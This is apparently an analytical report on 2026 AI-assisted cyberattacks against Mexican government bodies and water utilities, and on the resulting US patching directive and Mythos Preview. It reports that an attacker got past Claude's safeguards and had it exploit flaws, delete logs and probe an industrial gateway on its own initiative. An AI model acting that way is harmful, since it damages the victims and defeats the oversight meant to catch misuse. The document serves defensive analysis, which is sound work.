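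ThaiCERT's version has nine public bodies and one financial institution, which makes ten victims. The difference may have arisen because Paganini counted the institution twice. That is only a guess, but nine is the better number for government victims. Gambit's February post reports the tax authority and at least eight other government organisations, and its April report names nine. Bloomberg lists the same organisations except Mexico City's health department.

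The nine victims also vary widely in size. Four are entire state governments, and in Jalisco the attacker planted rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's presence, across 20 state agencies. Counting each agency separately would make the total far higher.

Gambit described the attacker differently in its two publications. In February it wrote of "a small group of individuals directing AI", a description Live Science used even after Gambit's technical report came out in April. The title of that report refers to a single operator, as does Check Point Research. The later account deserves more weight because it comes from a fuller analysis, but the evidence can hardly rule out helpers. Saved sessions may show one consistent way of working, but two people sharing an account could leave a similar record, and a partner who sold the data would not appear in it. The safest reading is that one person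 ran the AI tools and may have had associates.

Gambit did not name a suspect. Its researchers told Bloomberg that they did not believe a foreign government was involved. The attacker wrote to Claude in Spanish, but this is weak evidence of where the attacker was from, since many people outside Mexico speak Spanish and anyone attacking Mexican systems has a reason to use it.

### What the Mexican authorities said

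None of the nine bodies confirmed a breach to Bloomberg. In the first version of Bloomberg's story, carried by Claims Journal as *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026), the tax authority, three of the states, Mexico City's civil registry and the Monterrey utility had not yet replied. The national digital agency said cybersecurity was a priority but did not comment on the breaches.

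SAT responded in time for a later version, saying it had reviewed its access logs and found no evidence of a breach. The electoral institute said it had identified no unauthorised access in recent months. Jalisco denied that its own systems had been breached and said the attack had affected only federal networks. That claim is hard to reconcile with the denials from the two national bodies, though Jalisco may only have been repeating news reports.

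SAT's answer does not rule out an intrusion, because an access log shows who connected to a system, and an intruder with an employee's password looks like that employee. The attacker had also instructed Claude to delete logs. A clean log would be convincing if SAT had kept a copy on a system the intruder could not reach, but the agency did not tell Bloomberg whether it had.

Gambit's evidence is detailed, and two AI companies took action against the accounts involved, so the intrusions very likely took place. The reported scale of the theft relies mostly on Gambit's own claims. Investigators could test it by comparing a sample of the stolen records with real taxpayers' entries.

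In December, before the story broke, the Mexican government announced an investigation of breaches at several public institutions. Valverde (2026), in *Mexico Probes Public Data Leaks as Insider Cyber Risks Grow*, reported in January that the anticorruption ministry had opened proceedings over alleged breaches of personal databases and was considering both outside hackers and leaks by insiders. Bloomberg could not establish whether the December announcement was related to the attack on SAT.

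The same ministry later found fault with how SAT handled personal data. El Imparcial's *IMSS, SAT y SHF* (October 2026) reports failings at the tax authority, the social security institute and the federal mortgage bank. The ministry's findings covered four cases with different kinds of violation, so they do not by themselves confirm Gambit's account.

Mexico also announced a National Cybersecurity Plan in 2026. Recorded Future's *Evaluating Mexico's New Cybersecurity Plan* (2026) calls it timely and predicts that it will strengthen national coordination. Coordination would have helped here, because the attacker moved between federal, state and municipal bodies over several weeks. If SAT had noticed the intrusion in December, a working alert system could have warned the states before the attacker reached them.

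Periódico Zócalo's *México enfrenta récord de ciberataques y brecha tecnológica* reports that the government has blocked millions of attempted intrusions and has sometimes had to close websites temporarily. Closing a site keeps attackers out, but it also prevents citizens who need the site from using it.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI did

Anthropic investigated Gambit's claims, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts involved. A representative acknowledged to Bloomberg that the attacker had eventually bypassed Claude's safeguards. The company said it uses examples of malicious activity to train its models, and that Claude Opus 4.6, then one of its newest, included probes that could disrupt misuse.

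OpenAI also banned the attacker's accounts and said that its tools had refused the attacker's attempts to break its rules. That is hard to reconcile with the 2,597 reports that GPT-4.1 produced. The statement could still be accurate if OpenAI meant only the requests that its systems recognised as violations, and not the larger number that they answered. A request to summarise a server's settings looks like routine administration, and a model given only those settings has little evidence that the server belongs to someone other than the user.

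Anthropic's statement suggests that it acted on Gambit's information, whereas in the GTG-1002 case its own monitoring detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed attack. The Mexican campaign lasted about seven weeks, and The Star does not report that either company warned a Mexican agency during that time. A government can't rely on an AI provider to notice an attack in time, even when the attacker uses a closely monitored American model for most of the work.

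### Other thefts of Mexican government data

Several other leaks of Mexican public data became known during the same months, and it is easy to run them together.

On 30 December 2025, as the AI-assisted attack was beginning, SAT denied a breach of its mobile invoicing app. Mexico Business News' *SAT Denies Claims of Data Breach* (2025) reports that somebody had offered 120,000 digital tax receipts for sale. That claim concerned one app and much less data than the AI-assisted attack.

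In January 2026 a group called Chronus leaked 2.3 terabytes of data on about 36 million people, roughly 15 times the volume that Gambit reported. According to a document that TV Azteca published, the government's digital agency acknowledged that the intruders had relied partly on valid usernames and passwords, which it then had to disable.

The leak most likely to be confused with these breaches came in June. e-consulta's *Hackean 9 dependencias mexicanas y roban 405 millones de registros, reportan* (2026) reports the theft of 405 million records from nine Mexican bodies. Both lists happen to have nine names, and both include SAT, but the other names differ. The June list includes IMSS Bienestar, which provides public healthcare, the workers' lender Fonacot, the government's digital login service Llave MX and the National Autonomous University. The headline and summary do not mention AI.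 On that evidence, the June theft should not be classed as an AI-assisted attack, and its records should not be added to Gambit's totals.

Attackers did use AI in another campaign against Mexico that spring. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, investigated an intrusion in April 2026 at a transport organisation. The campaign also affected federal ministries and municipal water utilities. Unit 42 saw the attackers try one numbered script after another until they collected the data they wanted. It also found that a server used in the operation hosted a web interface for working with several AI models. From these two observations, it concluded that the attackers had relied on language models to write their scripts.

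This evidence is weaker than Gambit's. Unit 42 wrote that the attackers' prompts were visible on the exposed server, but it quoted none of them. The numbered scripts could also have been written without AI, since people number their scripts too when the first versions fail. Still, the attackers set up an interface to AI models on their own server, presumably to use it.

The security company CloudSEK tracks the same campaign as Operation Escaneo. Eventus Security's *Operation Escaneo Targets Mexican Government and Financial Institutions* attributes it, with medium confidence, to a group known as MexicanMafia and includes tax authorities among the targets. The dates and some of the targets overlap with those of the June theft, so a connection is conceivable, but neither Unit 42 nor Eventus mentions the 405 million records. Unit 42 cites Gambit's case as an example of attackers using several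 models but does not show that the same people were responsible for both.

### The weaknesses and the missing defences

The attacker had 20 exploits, each for a different publicly catalogued software flaw. Fixes usually exist for such flaws, so patching would probably have blocked most of them. Some of the compromised systems were so old that their makers no longer supported them. The usual defence is to replace such systems or, until there is money to do so, to cut them off from the internet and the rest of the network.

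Patching has to be nearly complete to stop an attacker who has 20 exploits and an AI agent. If an agency has fixed the first vulnerability, the attacker can try the next, and the agent means each attempt takes little effort. The defenders also had very little time to react, because the first commands ran on a government server 40 minutes after Claude's refusal. At that point, only a fix already in place or software that blocked the attack automatically could have stopped it.

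Passwords helped the attacker spread. In Michoacán, 2,000 accounts had passwords stored as readable text. Systems should store a scrambled version that is hard to reverse. Valverde (2026), in *Hackers Allegedly Used AI Platforms to Breach Mexican Government*, also names credential management as a weakness. Multifactor authentication would have made many of the stolen staff passwords useless by themselves. It does less for the accounts that programs use to log in to one another, because no person can supply the second proof. Agencies have to protect those accounts by changing their passwords regularly and restricting what the accounts can do.

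Excessive permissions let the attacker turn limited access into much broader access. In one case SOCRadar describes, Claude gained full control of a server because an ordinary account could change something that ran with administrator rights. Least privilege, which gives each account only the permissions it needs, would have prevented this. In Jalisco, the attacker reached the system that runs the state's virtual servers, and whoever controls such a system effectively controls every server on it. Agencies can restrict these systems to a few administrators with separate accounts and block access from the rest of the network.

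Poor segmentation was perhaps the most damaging weakness. An attacker who entered SAT through one public-facing server gained access to 305 internal ones, and in Jalisco a single intrusion spread across 20 agencies. Barriers between those systems would have forced the attacker to break in again at each one, taking more time and creating more chances of discovery.

Better monitoring could have limited the theft even after all of that had failed. A tax official normally looks up one taxpayer at a time, so an account that reads millions of records should set off an alarm or lose its connection. SOCRadar recommends watching for abnormal database queries and rapid movement between machines. The look-up program the attacker installed at SAT would have been harder to catch, because it could fetch records one at a time, much as a legitimate service does.

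The official explanation of the Chronus leak suggests similar conditions elsewhere in the Mexican government. The document from TV Azteca describes systems more than 20 years old and inherited platforms that private contractors ran with poor maintenance, patching and supervision. The Chronus leak was a different attack, but the document makes Gambit's description of the weaknesses more credible.

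Gambit drew a more pessimistic lesson. "No amount of prevention investment would have made this attack impossible," it wrote in February, arguing that organisations should give priority to recovering from attacks. The company had a commercial interest in that conclusion because it sells recovery products. It released its findings together with the announcement that it had raised $61 million from investors, Claims Journal reports. This is a reason to examine the advice separately, but not to reject the evidence of the intrusions, which Anthropic's response largely supports.

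The advice fits this attack poorly, because backups cannot undo the theft of records. Good backups do help an agency recover when an attacker destroys its systems, and Gambit is right that this attacker could have destroyed a great deal. Gambit's April report also contains a counterexample to its February claim, at least about how far an attack spreads. The attacker got into Monterrey's water utility with the help of the same AI models but failed to move further, which SOCRadar attributes mainly to better patching, maintenance and password handling.

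## Water utilities: Monterrey and Minnesota, January to August 2026

For most of the nine Mexican public bodies, the main risk was to their data. The water utility in Monterrey, which the same attacker entered in January 2026, also ran pumps and valves, and Claude found a possible route to them. In late July, attackers stopped a small town's water plant in Minnesota. Three weeks later, US agencies warned that attackers were using AI-written programs against industrial controllers. The official accounts, however, give no evidence that AI played any part in the Minnesota shutdown.

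### Office networks and control systems

A water utility's office network handles email, billing, purchasing and staff records. Its operational technology (OT) consists of the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. Programmable logic controllers (PLCs) do much of this work. They are small industrial computers that read sensors and switch machinery on and off. A PLC might start a pump when a tank runs low and stop it when the tank is full.

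Managers want tank levels in their reports, and engineers want to check a pump without driving to it. Utilities therefore install gateways, servers that pass information between the OT and office networks. If a utility has segmented the two networks properly, an intruder who takes over a clerk's computer still can't send a command to a pump.

This boundary matters partly because controllers are hard to repair, and a utility that cannot fix a controller has to keep attackers from reaching it. Mike Searight, a former chief information officer of Waco, Texas, explains in McLaughlin's NPR story *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front in the Iran* (2026) that the manufacturer has to certify each fix, the utility may have to stop the plant to install it, and some flaws have no fix.

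Attackers can reach a controller by breaking into the office network and crossing the boundary, as the attacker in Monterrey tried to do. They can also bypass the office network by finding a controller connected directly to the internet, often through a cellular modem. The attackers in July used this second route.

### Monterrey: an attempt to cross the boundary

Gambit Security found the attacker's files and asked Dragos to examine the ones from the water utility because Dragos specialises in industrial systems. The attacker probably entered the office network through a vulnerable web server or with stolen credentials, according to TeckNexus' *AI-Assisted OT Attacks*.

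According to Dragos' *AI in the Breach*, the attacker told Claude to explore that network. Claude found a server running an industrial gateway with a web management page. It identified the gateway as a route towards the utility's control systems and rated it a valuable target. Nobody had told Claude to look for such systems, and Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* states that the attacker had "no meaningful OT knowledge".

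The management page required a single password. Claude studied the manufacturer's documentation, compiled lists of likely passwords and ran an automated guessing attack. Two rounds of guesses failed, and the attacker went back to stealing data elsewhere, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion*. Dragos found no further evidence that the attacker had breached the OT.

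The attempt failed because Claude could not guess the password. Segmentation did less to stop it, because an intruder in the office network could open the gateway's login page and start guessing. A stricter design would have let only a few designated computers reach that page and required a second proof of identity. The gateway platform offered control as well as monitoring, so a correct guess could have been serious, though the controllers behind it may have had their own protections.

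SOCRadar's view that good upkeep contained the attacker is therefore correct about the gateway's password. But Dragos describes a significant compromise of the office network, so the utility did not contain the attacker near the point of entry.

The recovered files are good evidence of what Claude attempted, but weaker evidence that nothing else happened. Only the utility's own records could rule out a later attempt that left no trace in the attacker's files.

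The attacker's main tool inside the network was a 17,000-line script with 49 modules for tasks such as collecting passwords and moving between machines. Claude wrote all of it from publicly known techniques and revised it whenever something failed. Dragos estimates that the AI cut tool-building from days or weeks to hours.

The gateway was probably not difficult to recognise, since its documentation was available, but a thief who wanted identity records had little reason to look it up. Dragos argues that far more attackers know office networks than know industrial ones, and that AI will lead some of them to control systems they would otherwise have overlooked. The argument is plausible, although it rests on one intrusion, in which the attacker lost interest once the guesses failed.

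An attacker who finds a gateway is also still far from being able to operate a plant. Dragos saw no new industrial techniques in Monterrey, and it has not seen attackers use autonomous AI to disrupt infrastructure. WaterISAC, which shares threat warnings among American water utilities, similarly does not yet consider AI-enabled attacks autonomous or highly sophisticated, but it warns in *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* that they make common weaknesses quicker to exploit. In Monterrey, the attacker was seeking a route to the OT within hours of entering the office network.

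Dragos, which sells network monitoring products, concludes that utilities can no longer rely on prevention alone and should also monitor their control networks for intruders. The advice is sound even though a preventive measure worked in this case, because the next attacker may guess a valid login, and a burst of failed logins on a page that few employees use is easy to spot.

### Minnesota: controllers on the open internet

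On the morning of 27 July 2026, a water operator in Braham, a Minnesota city of about 1,700 people, found that the treatment plant's pump was not working. The city said in a statement that attackers had shut down the operating controls, which stopped the well and the plant (MPR News, *Officials in Minnesota cities say cyberattacks targeted water systems*, 2026). It reported no damage to the plant and no effect on water quality.

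Stengle and Tucker (2026) reported for the Associated Press that Braham briefly had only the water in its tower. The city asked residents to use less, and workers took manual control of the pump and restored the flow in about two hours.

The attackers had targeted more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota that Sunday and Monday. Minnesota's IT agency counted a system as affected if investigators had confirmed malicious activity in its technology, whether or not the water supply suffered, according to Michigan Public's *FBI investigates as Michigan joins Minnesota in reporting cyberattacks on its water* (2026). Paganini's *Hackers Strike Minnesota Water Utilities, One Plant Briefly Offline* (2026) reports that most of the utilities kept running on backup procedures. Plymouth, for example, disconnected cellular equipment at two water towers as a precaution.

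Utilities in other states had the same trouble. The FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which oversees drinking water, described incidents in at least seven states in their 30 July notice, *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026). CISA later counted more than 100 internet-exposed water systems that attackers had targeted in July, though eSecurity Planet's *Hackers Target Over 100 U.S. Water Systems in a Single Month* (2026) notes that not all of them were necessarily breached.

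The attackers found controllers that anyone on the internet could reach, some of which still had their default passwords. They changed the controllers' settings and passwords, so the utilities' staff could no longer monitor the equipment or, in some cases, control it.

The machinery in Braham was therefore intact, and workers could run it by hand as soon as they understood the problem. Elsewhere, effects included flooding and loss of pressure, which can let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes. Clayton County, near Atlanta, briefly told residents to boil their water after a pumping station failed. According to the FBI and EPA, the severity of the effects depended partly on whether a controller ran equipment or only monitored it, and on whether staff could switch to manual operation. CISA (2026) reported that some utilities had to operate manually for a sustained period.

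At least one organisation found that somebody had altered the programs on its controllers at several sites. This could be more dangerous than a lockout because staff notice a lockout quickly, whereas equipment running the wrong instructions may appear to work. The FBI and EPA advise utilities to check backups for malicious changes before restoring them.

American intelligence agencies judged that Iran was probably behind the Minnesota attacks, according to officials cited in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. spy agencies suspect Iran launched cyberattack on Minnesota water facilities* (2026). As of 27 August, the US government had not publicly attributed the July campaign. Four days before the attacks, CISA (2026) updated advisory AA26-097A about Iranian-affiliated hackers attacking industrial controllers. Paganini rightly warned that the timing, though suggestive, does not prove a connection.

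### The August advisory on AI-written attack code

Neither CISA's alert of 30 July nor the FBI and EPA's notice mentions AI. The attackers could have used it to find targets or write scripts, and a utility's records might not show this. But changing the settings of an unprotected controller does not require AI, so the present evidence does not justify counting the Minnesota attacks as AI-assisted breaches.

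AI first appears in the official record three weeks later, in *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, 2026). The National Security Agency and the Department of Energy issued this advisory (CISA number AA26-231A) with the other three agencies, and NSA (2026) announced it on 19 August.

The agencies report that attackers were using AI to write scripts for breaking into Siemens S7 controllers, a family that includes old models and ones that run safety systems. The attackers drew on public information about known flaws and disguised the scripts as ordinary monitoring tools. They used internet scanning services to find controllers with outdated software or weak protection, and used the scripts to both read and change the controllers' memory.

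According to the advisory, the attackers used AI to write and rapidly revise code, which the agencies believe greatly reduces the time and expertise an attacker needs. Nothing in the advisory suggests that an AI agent chose the targets or ran the attacks. The agencies do not explain how they established that AI had written the scripts, so outsiders cannot tell how much it contributed.

The advisory describes no physical failure or restoration of service. It lists disruption, equipment damage and safety incidents as possible consequences. The agencies judge that the attackers were probably studying their targets and preparing for later attacks, but still call the threat active because the attackers were working against real installations in the United States.

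The stopped pump in Braham and the AI-written scripts therefore come from separate official accounts. The equipment also differed. When the FBI and EPA issued their July notice, the FBI had seen that pattern of attack only on Rockwell Automation controllers. A connection is still possible. Security Affairs' *CISA Urges Utilities to Remove Internet-Exposed PLCs After Minnesota Attacks* reports that CISA's July update had already extended its warning about Iranian-affiliated attackers to Siemens and Schneider Electric devices. But the Siemens advisory names no attacker. Copia, a software vendor that compared the two advisories, found that both list internet exposure combined with weak login checks as the cause, and that neither reports a new flaw in the controllers.

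### Segmentation and exposed controllers

In Monterrey, an attacker who had already compromised the office network still had to get past the gateway. The July attackers did not need access to an office network. Separating a town's billing computers from its pumps does not protect a pump whose controller has its own connection to the internet.

Segmentation therefore has to cover every connection, including those the utility does not know about. CISA warned that staff, suppliers and contractors had installed cellular modems that may be missing from a utility's records, and that even organisations with mature security should check for them. Contractors can also spread a weakness by setting up several customers' networks in much the same way, so an attacker who gets into one can repeat the method at the others.

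The comparison is limited because the attackers had different aims. The Monterrey attacker wanted data and gave up on the gateway after two rounds of password guessing, whereas the July attackers set out to interfere with equipment. A decent password stopped an opportunist in Monterrey, but it might not have stopped someone determined to reach the pumps.

AI also seems to help attackers differently on the two routes. In Monterrey, it mainly helped by spotting the gateway and working out its purpose. Attackers have much less to discover about an exposed controller, because scanning services already list such devices and many factory passwords are public. AI probably helps there by writing code that works on a particular controller model, as in the Siemens advisory. However fast AI writes that code, attackers cannot use it on a controller they cannot reach, so disconnecting controllers is a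 more dependable defence than trying to patch every one in time.

Braham has since taken its plant off the internet, but its public works staff of two now has to run it by hand, according to the University of Minnesota's *Cyberattacks in Minnesota expose vulnerability of U.S. water systems* (2026). Brandon Huston of the Minnesota Wastewater Operators Association told NPR that he had kept remote technology out of his own system because securing it would take too much time, money and expertise.

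CISA allows remote access through a VPN or gateway, but never directly to the controller. A small utility that follows this advice is in roughly Monterrey's position, with a login page between an intruder and the equipment. That login needs a second proof of identity, and someone has to notice repeated failed attempts.

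## Faster patching and AI code review by governments, April to August 2026

Unlike a town's pumps, tax-filing websites have to stay connected to the internet. Agencies that run such systems have to fix software flaws before attackers use them. In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model so good at attacking software that the company would not release it to the public. Two months later CISA ordered federal agencies to fix the most dangerous flaws within three days.

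### How a published fix helps attackers

When a software maker publishes a fix, attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program to see what changed and work out the flaw. They then need an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to break in, and it may work against any organisation that has not installed the fix. Writing one could take a specialist days or weeks, so organisations that patched slowly often avoided a breach. In the GTG-1002 campaign, Claude found flaws and wrote exploits for them within hours.

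Heaton (2026), in *Patching by severity is over. Here's what replaces it*, cites Checkmarx, a security company, for figures showing that the median time between a flaw's disclosure and its first use in an attack fell from 840 days in 2018 to under two now. Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* cites a Google analysis that put the average for 2024 at minus one day, meaning attackers typically struck before a fix existed. The Checkmarx and Google figures measure different things and do not form a single trend. Google's data come from the year before the first disclosed campaigns in which AI agents did most of the work, so agents cannot explain the whole decline. But they may let less skilled attackers move as fast as the most skilled already did.

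Meanwhile, the median time to install a fix rose from 32 to 43 days, according to Heaton's account of Verizon's 2026 study of data breaches. About 31 per cent of breaches began with an exploited flaw, making flaws a more common way in than stolen passwords for the first time. The study also looked at CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, a list of flaws that attackers have already used. Organisations fully fixed only 26 per cent of those flaws in 2025, down from 38 per cent a year earlier, according to the security company Tenable. These figures cover organisations in general, and federal agencies may do better or worse.

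### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, the model found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and web browser without human help, and combined several flaws into a single attack. Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing, so that they could fix important software first. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes this as "differential access" for a few major technology companies. When a company fixes a browser or an operating system, it protects everyone who installs the update, including governments without access to the model.

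The British government's AI Security Institute tested the model independently. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. The networks on which the model succeeded were vulnerable, and the institute could not determine whether it could attack well-defended systems, Quinn reported for the technology site Digit. This uncertainty offers limited reassurance to public bodies that have unsupported servers and readable passwords, as several of the Mexican victims did.

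*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence published by the research group Epoch AI on 11 June, treats finding a flaw and exploiting it as separate skills. For exploitation, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025. The uncertainty range was 3 to 13 months, but even the low end is a real jump. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend. Some commentators had thought the two models equal, partly because some tests had used an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview.

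The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142 per cent above the 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. The rise may reflect a much better model, increased spending, or both. Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and organisations that suddenly spend far more on searching will find more flaws even with an older one. The startup AISLE claimed that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased.

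Epoch AI's most useful test case is curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Its maintainers had reportedly already checked the code with several AI tools, and Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. This suggests that earlier tools had already found most of what an AI could find there. But curl is only one program, and it has been checked far more thoroughly than the typical government application. Epoch AI concluded that the model's main advantages in finding flaws were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws are serious. Both save time for the people who have to check each finding.

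### CISA's three-day deadline

On 10 June, CISA issued Binding Operational Directive (BOD) 26-04, an order that civilian federal agencies must follow. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) gives attackers' use of AI as one reason for the order, because it may shorten the time defenders have between the release of a fix and the first attack. The directive exempts national security systems and certain systems of the Department of War and the intelligence agencies. It does not bind states, cities, universities, hospitals or utilities, although CISA encourages them to follow it.

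Agencies rank each flaw by four questions:

1. Is the affected system publicly exposed, meaning that untrusted outsiders can reach it over the internet or another public network?
2. Is the flaw in the KEV catalogue?
3. Can an attacker reliably automate every step up to and including exploitation?
4. Would the attacker gain total control of the affected software, or only partial control?

CISA publishes its own answers to the last three questions for each catalogued flaw. Only the agency can answer the first, because the answer depends on how it has set up its network. The answers determine the deadline, as the decision table in CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* sets out:

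| In KEV catalogue | Publicly exposed | Automatable | Deadline if partial control | Deadline if total control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 days | 3 days, with forensic triage |
| Yes | Yes | No | 14 days | 3 days, with forensic triage |
| Yes | No | Yes | 14 days | 3 days, with forensic triage |
| Yes | No | No | 14 days | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Yes | 14 days | 3 days |
| No | Yes | No | 60 days | 14 days |
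| No | No | Yes | 60 days | 60 days |
| No | No | No | Next major upgrade | Next major upgrade |

Agencies have three days to fix a flaw that meets at least three of the four conditions, and never more than 14 days to fix one that attackers have already used. They can extend the deadline from three days to 14 for some flaws on an exposed server by taking the server off the internet, which helps when a fix would break something important.

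Forensic triage means checking whether attackers got in before the agency installed the fix, which does not remove an intruder who is already inside. Evidence held in a computer's memory disappears when the machine restarts, so staff need to save it first. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* summarises the timetable in CISA's implementation guidance. The clock starts when CISA adds a flaw to the catalogue. Within two hours, staff should establish whether triage applies and, if it does, call in a response team. Over the rest of the first day, they should save the evidence, install the fix and isolate affected systems. They should spend the second day looking for signs of lateral movement and exfiltration, and finish a report by the end of the third.

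Few small organisations could keep to that timetable on a holiday weekend, but CISA says it will seldom be necessary. Chris Butera, the agency's acting head of cybersecurity, told reporters that about 1 per cent of federal agencies' flaws needed a fix within three days, and that more than 60 per cent could wait for the next system update. AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies* also quotes him as saying that agencies "will be able to meet" the deadline despite severe cuts to their staff and budgets, and that CISA could help with triage. At 1 per cent, a department with 50,000 open flaws would still have 500 to fix within three days.

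In its alert *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), the law firm Wiley calls the directive's timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic". It also notes that the directive does not address flaws that have no fix, or flaws that attackers are using but CISA has not yet catalogued. Google's figure of minus one day suggests that such cases are common among exploited flaws. Patching deadlines cannot help with them, so agencies need defences that work after a break-in, such as segmentation.

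### What the directive replaced, and when it takes effect

CISA (2026) says BOD 26-04 harmonises and improves two older directives, BOD 19-02 on internet-facing systems and BOD 22-01, which created the KEV catalogue. According to the security company runZero, agencies usually had two or three weeks to fix a catalogued flaw and occasionally had one or three days. runZero found the reasons for the short deadlines "a little mysterious". BOD 22-01 required agencies to report their progress but set no penalty for missing a deadline, SecurityWeek notes.

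Agencies had until 7 August 2026 to update their policies, and the new timelines become compulsory on 7 December. CISA set some very short deadlines before then. On 25 August it catalogued a flaw in Gitea, a program for storing and sharing source code, and gave agencies until 28 August to fix it, ComplianceHub.Wiki reports. *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* (DiMolfetta, 2026), published on Tuesday 27 October, reports a similar order about PHP, a programming language used to build many websites.

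There can be no compliance figures for the full timetable before December, and later figures may be incomplete. CISA tracks progress on a dashboard that relies on agencies to keep it up to date. IANS Research's *Prep for CISA’s New Patch Requirements and Timelines* (2026) reports that many agencies have blocked the internet addresses from which CISA scans their systems. The directive requires agencies to maintain access for those scans and to confirm every quarter which of their addresses are exposed. If some agencies fail to do so, a high compliance rate may leave out systems that nobody has counted, a problem similar to Minnesota's forgotten cellular modems.

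Companies that sell cloud services to the government face a clearer penalty. FedRAMP (2026), the federal programme that certifies those services, had planned to make its own faster patching rules compulsory in June 2027. After CISA's directive, it moved the date to 7 December 2026, and it will revoke the certification of any service that still does not follow the rules after 7 March 2027. Most older services scan monthly, which FedRAMP considers insufficient. A monthly scan could easily miss a three-day deadline by weeks. Other contractors must follow BOD 26-04 only if their contracts require it, though CISA told agencies to review those contracts.

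### The risk in waiting

Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, called the approach "ruthless prioritization" in GovCIO Media's *CISA Overhauls Federal Cyber Risk Model With New Directive*, and said that people had to accept that some systems matter less than others. That is sensible for an agency that cannot fix everything, because staff who work on a harmless flaw in an isolated printer have less time for the public login page.

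But the table ranks flaws one at a time, and attackers can combine them. Epoch AI reports that Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks both tried Mythos Preview and found that it could chain several minor flaws into a serious attack. Each flaw in such a chain might have a deadline of 60 days or none at all. The table also gives more time for systems that outsiders cannot reach, although intruders attack those systems during lateral movement. A flaw that would give an attacker total control of an internal server can wait for the next upgrade if attackers have not used it and cannot automate the attack.

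The question about automation may also become outdated quickly, because whether an attacker can automate an exploit depends on the tools available, and AI models are getting better at this work. FedRAMP's rules require cloud providers to assume that attackers can automate an exploit unless there is evidence that they can't. If federal agencies made the same assumption, they would have to fix an exposed flaw that gives total control within three days instead of 14, even before anyone had used it. This would be safer, but it would give agencies more urgent work than CISA's estimate of 1 per cent suggests.

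### Mythos and the government's own code

CISA did not have Mythos Preview when Anthropic announced it. On 11 June, Kelley (2026) reported in *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access* that officials had considered letting the agency use it to scan federal networks. On 17 June, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* that CISA had received access about a week earlier, but that the White House had not set clear parameters for its use. CISA therefore received the tool about two months after technology companies, which got it in April.

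By early July, CISA was using Anthropic's Mythos model to scan government code repositories, according to unnamed sources in The News International's *Why the US cyber agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026). Forbes México's *Agencia de defensa cibernética de EU usa Mythos de Anthropic* (2026) described the aim as finding flaws that could let in foreign spies and criminals. Stanciuc (2026), in *US cyber agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos to audit government code*, noted that the work began only months after a standoff between Anthropic and the White House.

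The sources did not establish how much code CISA had scanned, and CISA does not appear to have published how many flaws it found or how many of them agencies have fixed. Without those numbers, the scanning is not evidence that systems have become safer.

Scanning code is also narrower than the network scanning that officials had discussed in June. It can find a programming mistake in a benefits form before an attacker does, which is valuable because no outside vendor will look for flaws in a program that only one agency uses. But source code does not normally reveal a weak password chosen by an administrator, a supplier's account with too many rights or a test server connected to the internet. Agencies also depend on companies to check much of the software they buy, because those companies do not hand over the source code.

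In June, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software* that testing of Mythos had exposed flaws in classified systems. The deadlines in BOD 26-04 would not apply to those fixes because the directive does not cover national security systems.

### The public bodies without access

By the summer, the public bodies known to have used Mythos Preview were national ones with specialist staff, namely the AI Security Institute, CISA and probably some American security agencies. The partners whose results Epoch AI describes are technology companies and software projects, not states, cities, universities or hospitals. A few of these institutions may have had access without saying so, but a programme meant to secure the world's most important software had little reason to include local systems such as a county's property register.

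These bodies still benefit when Microsoft or Mozilla fixes a product they use. They benefit much less where they run their own programs. No Glasswing partner would normally check those programs, and ARTEX's users have attacked them with much cheaper models than Mythos.

Stronger models alone would not solve the problem for local governments. If AISLE is right about small open models, which anyone can download, a university could already use them to find many of the flaws in its own software. Repairing an old enrolment system would still require a programmer who understands it well, and that person may have retired.

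### Whether AI favours defenders

There is a good argument that AI will help defenders more than attackers. A software maker has the full source code, can search it before release and can fix a flaw once for all its customers. Attackers often have to work without the source code. With enough searching, software makers could in principle find most of the serious flaws before attackers do. This is already plausible for a web browser, which has a large security team and updates itself on most people's computers.

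Protecting a public body takes more steps. Somebody has to confirm that the flaw is real, write a fix, check that it breaks nothing and publish it. The agency then has to learn that the fix exists and find every machine that needs it, because an attacker needs only one that was missed. It also has to install the fix, perhaps during working hours while people are using the service.

AI has made bugs much easier to find, but the later steps in fixing them have not kept up. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft used AI to search six open-source projects for bugs. They turned thousands of raw findings into 99 checked reports, which they sent privately to the projects. The checking spared maintainers thousands of messages, but they still had 99 reports to deal with.

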